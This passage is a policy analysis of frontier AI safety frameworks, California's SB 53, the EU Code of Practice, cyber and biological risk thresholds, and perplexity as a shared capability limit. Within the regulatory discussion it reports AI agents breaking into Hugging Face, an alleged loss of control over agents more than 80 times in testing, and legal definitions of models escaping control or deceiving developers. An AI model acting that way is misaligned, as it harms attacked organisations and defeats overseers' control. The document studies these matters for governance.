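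A real case came three days after the paper's date. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed TLO once in ten attempts with the same token limit. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that four publicly available closed-weight models had already completed TLO, the strongest in six or seven of ten attempts. The floor would treat all five models alike despite the difference in their success rates.

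NIST took Kimi K3's one completion as evidence that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. This is reasonable, because a model can't get through 32 steps by guessing. But one success is poor evidence of how often a model can succeed. If the floor is meant to detect the first sign of an ability, it could require one completion and no interval. If it is meant to detect a dependable ability, it needs a cutoff above zero and more attempts.

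### Why the method gives no biological floor

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but count casualties instead of dollars. They don't arrive at a floor that anyone could use today.

In biology, there are no past events on which to calibrate the formula. The number of sophisticated modern attacks is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt would succeed, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three and say how uncertain they are, but they cannot check their estimates against real attacks. Cybersecurity researchers can compare theirs with breach reports and test results and correct them.

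There is also no shared test of the whole process from planning to harm. The paper's criteria for such a test are that it still distinguishes between strong models, that independent groups have confirmed it, and that it covers every stage. The paper describes TLO as close to meeting these criteria for cyberattacks. For biology, Anthropic's uplift trials come closest, but only Anthropic runs them and outsiders can't repeat them. Other groups have asked experts to judge the risk or compared people working with and without AI. None of these studies estimates every stage against a clear baseline using a method that companies share.

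The paper instead describes a possible future floor. Experts would estimate how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage, and many simulations would be run across the range of their answers. A model would reach the floor if the overall chance of success at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulations. This rule is cautious because a doubling in only a tenth of the simulations would be enough.

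The proposal would count only improvements at the stages that now hold attackers back, on the grounds that gains elsewhere leave the overall chance of success unchanged. That doesn't follow from its formula. If a process has two steps, with success chances of 40 percent and 1 percent, the overall chance is 0.4 percent. Doubling either step's chance raises the overall chance to 0.8 percent. Gains at the easier step make almost no difference only if that step was already almost certain to succeed. Giving more weight to gains at the hardest steps would require a measure other than the ratio.

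Such a floor would also miss some attacks that the law covers. California's limit includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, while the paper's scenarios involve mass casualties. The paper therefore presents the floor as an addition to the legal limit.

They describe the missing floor as showing what researchers need to measure next. That is fair, and they were right not to invent a number. But by the same standard, they should have been more reluctant to publish a cyber target of 1.5 percent, since nobody has measured the exposure factors either.

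### Rough numbers or vague words

Anterola and colleagues' best argument for using numbers is that other people can find the mistakes. They published their inputs, so readers can see that the calculation leaves out help to existing criminals and that common attacks make up most of the total. Readers can't check Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" in this way, because two officials could agree with it while one imagines $1 billion in harm and the other $100 billion.

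The objection is that an invented number can mislead people more than an openly vague phrase. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores", and Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* criticizes numerical thresholds that lack rigorous justification. People easily drop caveats when they repeat a number. An official who remembers only "1.5 percent" might approve a company at 1.4 percent and reject one at 1.6, even though the range of estimates for the cost of cybercrime alone puts the target anywhere from 0.74 to 7.4 percent.

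Observing the actual damage would not correct the error either. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that data on cybercrime are too incomplete to show gradual increases caused by AI. An extra $67.9 billion would be a rise of about 14 percent in a total that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Nobody could tell from the damage data if the true increase were instead $7 billion or $200 billion.

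This objection is much stronger against the dollar target than against the floor. Testers can observe whether a model completes TLO, repeat the test and set the rule for judging the results, but they have no comparable way to confirm that vetted access reduces exposure to 0.5 percent of the public level.

The Bayesian networks that Jackson and colleagues propose offer a compromise, because they give ranges of probability instead of single figures. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI study from July 2026, makes a less ambitious estimate that covers one type of attack and draws on historical cases and a pilot survey of experts and forecasters. It concludes that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the most powerful exploits, worms that damage data would plausibly do billions of dollars of additional harm per year. This estimate is less precise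 than $67.9 billion, but it is tied to the specific ability that would cause the harm. The survey also asked about the chance of a single worm attack costing at least $10 billion, which is closer to what is needed for a law about single incidents.

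## Using the frameworks in regulation

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws that give frontier safety frameworks legal weight. California has Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York has the RAISE Act, and the EU has the AI Act, which works through a Code of Practice that developers can sign. According to the American Enterprise Institute's comparison *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the Illinois law has the same main parts as the other two states' laws: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

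| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who needs a framework | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | The same | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
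| Who sets the thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What must be measurable | Nothing | Nothing | The risk tiers |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not specify where those thresholds should lie or how precise they must be, so a developer can satisfy it with a threshold as vague as "significant help".

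The EU's Code goes further by requiring tiers that are measurable and based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no tier above Critical for cyberattacks, so once GPT-6 Astra reached Critical, that framework alone could no longer have met the Code's requirement for cyber risk. But signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and have to publish a summary only where managing the risk requires it, so the public may see less in Europe than in California.

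For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the highest fine is $1 million for one violation of SB 53 and $600 million for breaching the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, but a signatory that ignores its own tiers loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act.

### What California counts as catastrophic

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

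| Invented incident | Does the risk of it count under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| A model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent that kills 60 people | Yes |
| A model acting alone damages a power grid at a cost of $2 billion | Yes |
| A gang follows a model's advice in one break-in that costs $2 billion | Probably not, because people direct the attack |
| A model helps with 100,000 frauds that cost $5 billion in total | No, because each incident is too small |

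The third row shows how far the law's definition is from Google's cyber threshold. A Gemini model that coaches human hackers could reach that threshold without posing a catastrophic cyber risk as California defines it. In the nerve agent example, the law covers harm that falls below the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which reserves "severe harm" for thousands of casualties. A developer therefore can't assume that the thresholds in its own policy cover everything the law does.

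The definition also affects what companies have to report. SB 53 requires developers to report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. They must report a model that deceives them to get around controls only if this shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the state concluded that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto an earlier, broader bill.

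### A penalty for breaking one's own promise

A large developer that fails to follow its own framework can be fined under SB 53. This makes voluntary commitments enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to commit to less.

Suppose Companies A and B sell equally capable models. Company A's framework commits it to filters that stop at least 99 percent of the dangerous requests in a fixed test, while Company B's commits it to "appropriate safeguards". Both companies' filters stop 97 percent, so their customers are equally well protected. But Company A has broken its numerical commitment and could owe $1 million, while Company B can argue that 97 percent is appropriate.

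Company A can avoid the problem next time by deleting the number from its framework. SB 53 allows this but requires the company to publish a materially changed framework within 30 days and explain the change. xAI's framework fits this pattern. xAI published a version with numerical limits two days before SB 53 took effect and had removed the limits six months later, though it may have had other reasons for doing so.

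The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Company B would breach this rule if it called its filters appropriate while knowing that they barely worked. But a prosecutor would have to show that the statement was misleading, which is much harder than comparing 97 with 99.

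California can also sue frontier developers under laws other than SB 53. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, the state's first big case over a frontier developer's safety failures. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

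*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the claims. If they succeed, a company's safety statements could cost it far more than $1 million, whether or not those statements appear in a framework filed under SB 53.

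### Rules that borrow a company's labels

If a legislature required an outside test of every model that its developer rates "High or equivalent" for cyberattacks, it would avoid having to write a new definition, but the rule would cover models unevenly.

| Model | Developer's classification | Would the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No threshold in the RSP | Not if Anthropic decides what is equivalent |
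| A Gemini model over Google's cyber threshold | Critical Capability Level | Only if somebody accepts the two as equivalent |
| A Microsoft model that helps unskilled people exploit major flaws | Critical | Yes, though OpenAI might rate it only High |

Mythos Preview did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on the AI Security Institute's simulated network, so the rule would exclude one of the models that most needed the test. This would happen without any wrongdoing by Anthropic. A developer could even avoid the rule by deleting a level from its policy.

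The legislature could instead describe the ability itself, such as completing a named type of attack without human help, and choose a test for it. The regulator would then have to update the test, because a fixed one soon becomes too easy. Or the legislature could keep the companies' labels but let the regulator decide which levels are equivalent and treat any missing level as a reason to test. The second approach is quicker to write but leaves the regulator with all the difficulties of matching thresholds.

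### The public policy and the compliance filing

An official may receive a different document from the company's best-known one. Anthropic writes in a footnote to RSP 3.4 that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not a legal one, and that it meets SB 53's specific thresholds through separate compliance frameworks. Anyone who read only the RSP would miss the commitments that California can probably enforce most easily, including Anthropic's tiers for cyberattacks.

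OpenAI published a filing of this kind, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. The differences from its better-known policy are considerable.

| | Preparedness Framework, Version 2, April 15, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own safety policy | Shows how OpenAI's practices match Californian and European rules |
| Risks with levels | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | CBRN; cyber offense; loss of control |
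| Harmful manipulation | Left out | A heading, but no tiers |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes one incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Misaligned models | Research categories without thresholds | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |

Each document is stricter in some ways. The filing covers more risks and smaller incidents, but the Preparedness Framework contains the promise to halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Whether California could fine OpenAI for breaking that promise depends on whether the promise is part of the framework OpenAI adopted under SB 53. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, which suggests a connection but doesn't settle whether the filing makes every promise in it binding.

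An official should therefore ask the developer to state in writing which documents it accepts as its legal framework, including any that the main one refers to. Otherwise, a company could advertise the stronger promise in its public policy and be held only to the weaker one. The rule against misleading statements would limit this, but again the state would have to prove that the company misled people.

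Separate documents also make sense because a company that operates in several places may face four definitions of serious harm, and a single policy covering all of them would be hard for its staff to use. Anthropic says it wants to keep the RSP focused on the risks it considers most important. That is reasonable as long as the company publishes a table showing which thresholds in the two documents correspond and which have no counterpart.

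### Why let companies set the thresholds at all?

The best defense of SB 53's approach is that nobody yet knows enough to write good thresholds into law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put such laws into practice, describes an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, society stays exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to reduce this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

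The short history of frontier thresholds supports this argument. If California had copied Anthropic's AI research threshold into a statute in February 2026, courts would have had to apply wording that Anthropic itself found ambiguous by April. If it had copied xAI's limit, the law would have fixed a measure that can rank a more dangerous model below a safer one. AEI likewise considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

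But the argument works only if the evidence is good enough to learn from. This is why Singer and colleagues count the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years, along with which companies the law covers and how the state sorts incident reports. If a company promises only "appropriate" action, its framework produces little evidence, because no result could show that the promise was a bad one. A very detailed framework also has drawbacks. It can reveal security measures to attackers, go out of date within months, and expose the most open company to the most fines.

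A sensible compromise would let companies choose their thresholds but require each one to include a harm, a baseline, a test or type of evidence, and a consequence. The state would only need to send back frameworks that give no way to tell whether an uplift of 10 or 20 points is dangerous, without deciding that itself. Company B in the earlier example would then have to commit to a figure for its filters, and Company A would no longer have a reason to delete its figure.

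In a "trust but verify" approach, verification is the harder part. The Carnegie study expects many governments to want confidence that a model has been suitably safety-tested before they allow its release. It says California will need to strengthen its system of evaluators and get enough information about serious incidents. It also singles out recursive self-improvement as a problem the current law isn't equipped to handle. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries would be the natural place to look for signs of faster AI research, but because the companies write them, the state would need independent evidence to confirm them.

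Since working on the study, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under SB 53. Although the work came before these moves, a reader might want to see the same advice from people without such close ties to the companies and the agency.

California may not keep this approach for long. On November 18, the state published recommendations for baseline standards that every AI company would have to follow (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The plan includes independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement. An expert group of Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield,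 Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on the plan.

These are recommendations, so SB 53's rules still apply. Two recently signed laws will help with verification in the meantime. Senate Bill 813 sets up a system for independent organizations that assess AI models, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Until California sets its baseline, however, auditors will mostly assess companies against the companies' own thresholds.

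### Anthropic's principles and an industry standards body

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the pace of frontier development, and speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Embedded evaluators would help most with comparing thresholds, because they could see how a developer applies words such as "significant". Amodei notes that a White House accord has urged similar steps across the industry.

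Anthropic had set out more detailed duties in June. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, disclose the results and answer to the government. The Decoder reports the specifics:

- a risk report at least every six months
- a report on any serious security incident within 15 days
- at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer
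- a system that rates and assigns evaluators, so that companies can't pick the most lenient one
- government authority to block risky models

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that its proposed requirements for regular risk reports and independent evaluators go beyond what California and New York require. Anthropic already publishes risk reports every three to six months, so that requirement would add less work for it than for its competitors, though this doesn't make the proposal a bad idea. Assigning evaluators to developers would address a real weakness, since a developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator has some control over how critical the review will be.

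These duties would not make two thresholds equivalent. Two companies could each publish an excellent risk report and still disagree about whether a model that triples a novice's success rate is dangerous. If the government had the power to block models, it would eventually have to answer that question for each model.

The three largest developers may try to agree on standards first. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that they plan a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The companies know which tests have become too easy and which words their staff interpret differently, so they could probably write common definitions faster than a legislature.

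The danger is that the three companies would settle on thresholds they can all comfortably meet. Their standards could also gain legal importance without any vote, because SB 53 requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices. If the body recommended a weak cyber threshold, each company could cite it as the consensus. A regulator should at least ask to see the drafts, the objections the body rejected, and how the companies' current models would fare under the proposed wording.

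A government test before release would avoid this problem but would depend on the government's capacity to test models in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, probably the first part of OpenAI's essay on the subject. The proposal would require the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that CAISI's capacity to keep up would limit how strong the requirement is.

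If five labs each released one frontier model a month and each evaluation took one team three weeks, CAISI would need four full-time teams to complete 60 evaluations, or 180 weeks of work, a year. With two teams, it would miss the deadline for more than 40 percent of the models, and a lab could improve its chances of avoiding the test by releasing when the others do. The institute adds that whether a rule can be enforced depends on how its key terms are defined, which applies to government thresholds as much as to company ones.

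### Perplexity as a common yardstick

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, along with other measurements, as a shared way to tell when a model has reached a threshold.

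Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

Log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N]

N is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token. A better predictor has a lower score. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a 50 percent chance would score about 0.69, and one that gave each a 60 percent chance would score about 0.51.

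OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for this measure a week earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that modern models get most of their intelligence from training to predict very large amounts of text, so progress in prediction is the best guide to overall AI progress. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would agree not to cross certain limits until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for instance with a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

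The measure has three advantages for a regulator. It doesn't depend on a model's refusals, because developers measure it on the base model, before they train it to answer users. It can also register improvements after a model can answer every question on an ordinary benchmark. And it can reveal progress that thresholds based on computing power don't capture. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take only about 3.3 × 10^25 next year. Its perplexity would be the same, but SB 53 would no longer cover a developer that trains nothing larger.

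OpenAI also published its own scores, even though this put it at some disadvantage. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the scores of models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken 11 months at the old pace but takes about seven weeks at the new one, so developers who waited for the first sign of trouble in that range would have very little time to respond.

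The sevenfold figure exceeds the fivefold floor that Anterola and colleagues proposed, but METR's benchmark-based estimate for Anthropic was only 1.9. The two estimates are for different companies, but the difference in measures probably matters too, because nobody has shown that a sevenfold change in log-perplexity means sevenfold progress in what models can do. A speed limit of "five times" would therefore mean little unless the law also named the measure.

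Davidmanheim objects that scores per token aren't comparable between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because Anthropic's divide text into more tokens per word. This gives each token a lower score and makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit.

| | Lab X | Lab Y |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the same text | 5,000 characters | 5,000 characters |
| Number of tokens | 1,250 | 1,450 |
| Sum of negative logarithms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
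| Score per token | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Score per character | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In this invented example, both models predict the text equally well, but only Lab Y's appears to be in the range that worries Pachocki. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the difference. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject the raw score, but not perplexity.

OpenAI measured its models on code from its own systems that it had kept out of their training data. Other companies can't run the same test without seeing that code, and a model trained on similar code would have an advantage anyway. The number 0.68 would have no particular meaning on a different text. A shared limit would need a common text that no developer has trained on, and an independent body to keep it secret and run the test. The text should probably contain more than code, because a model could improve greatly at biology without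 becoming much better at predicting software.

O'Shei (2026) raises the most serious objection in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, arguing that perplexity scores do not correspond closely to real-world risk, autonomy or the misuse of tools. O'Shei would instead test whether models complete dangerous tasks and stay within their permissions in isolated environments. A developer can also use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking or research after measuring the base model. The perplexity score would not change, so a company close to the limit could move more of its effort to later training.

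Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several tracking measures, which seems about right. It could work well as an evaluation trigger. A developer whose model scored low enough would have to run deeper tests, and perhaps pause until they were complete, but the score alone would not establish that the model was dangerous. A model that scored higher would still need ordinary tests, because later training could have made it dangerous.

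The proposal is also far from a rule. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has specified neither the first limit nor the evidence needed to pass it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since Pachocki named a range in which new abilities are likely. But a company cannot breach the proposal until somebody names a limit, a test and a person with the power to stop training.

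### Questions to ask about a claimed equivalence

Suppose a company tells a regulator that its highest cyber threshold is "equivalent to OpenAI's Critical" and that it should therefore receive the same treatment. These questions would test the claim:

1. **Which two documents are you comparing, and can the state enforce them?** The company should give versions and dates, and say whether each threshold appears in its legal filing or only in its public policy.
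2. **Can you describe a model that would cross one threshold but not the other?** This is the most useful question, because almost any two thresholds have such a case. A company that can't think of one probably hasn't looked very hard.
3. **Would the same test result lead to the same verdict?** An official could give both companies one invented result, such as three successful attacks in ten attempts, and ask each to classify the model in writing without seeing the other's answer.
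4. **What do you do when you can't tell?** If one company must rule out the danger and the other must demonstrate it, identical wording won't lead to identical decisions.
5. **What must you do the next day?** The answer should cover security, internal use and release separately, and say what the company would have to stop doing.
6. **Does the answer depend on a competitor?** A promise that lapses when a rival is careless is not equivalent to one that doesn't.
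7. **If you rely on a shared score, what exactly did you measure?** For perplexity, that means the text, the unit, the version of the model and how much training came afterwards.
8. **Who will tell us when either threshold changes?** The regulator should treat the equivalence as expired on the day either company edits its framework, and ask for the comparison again.
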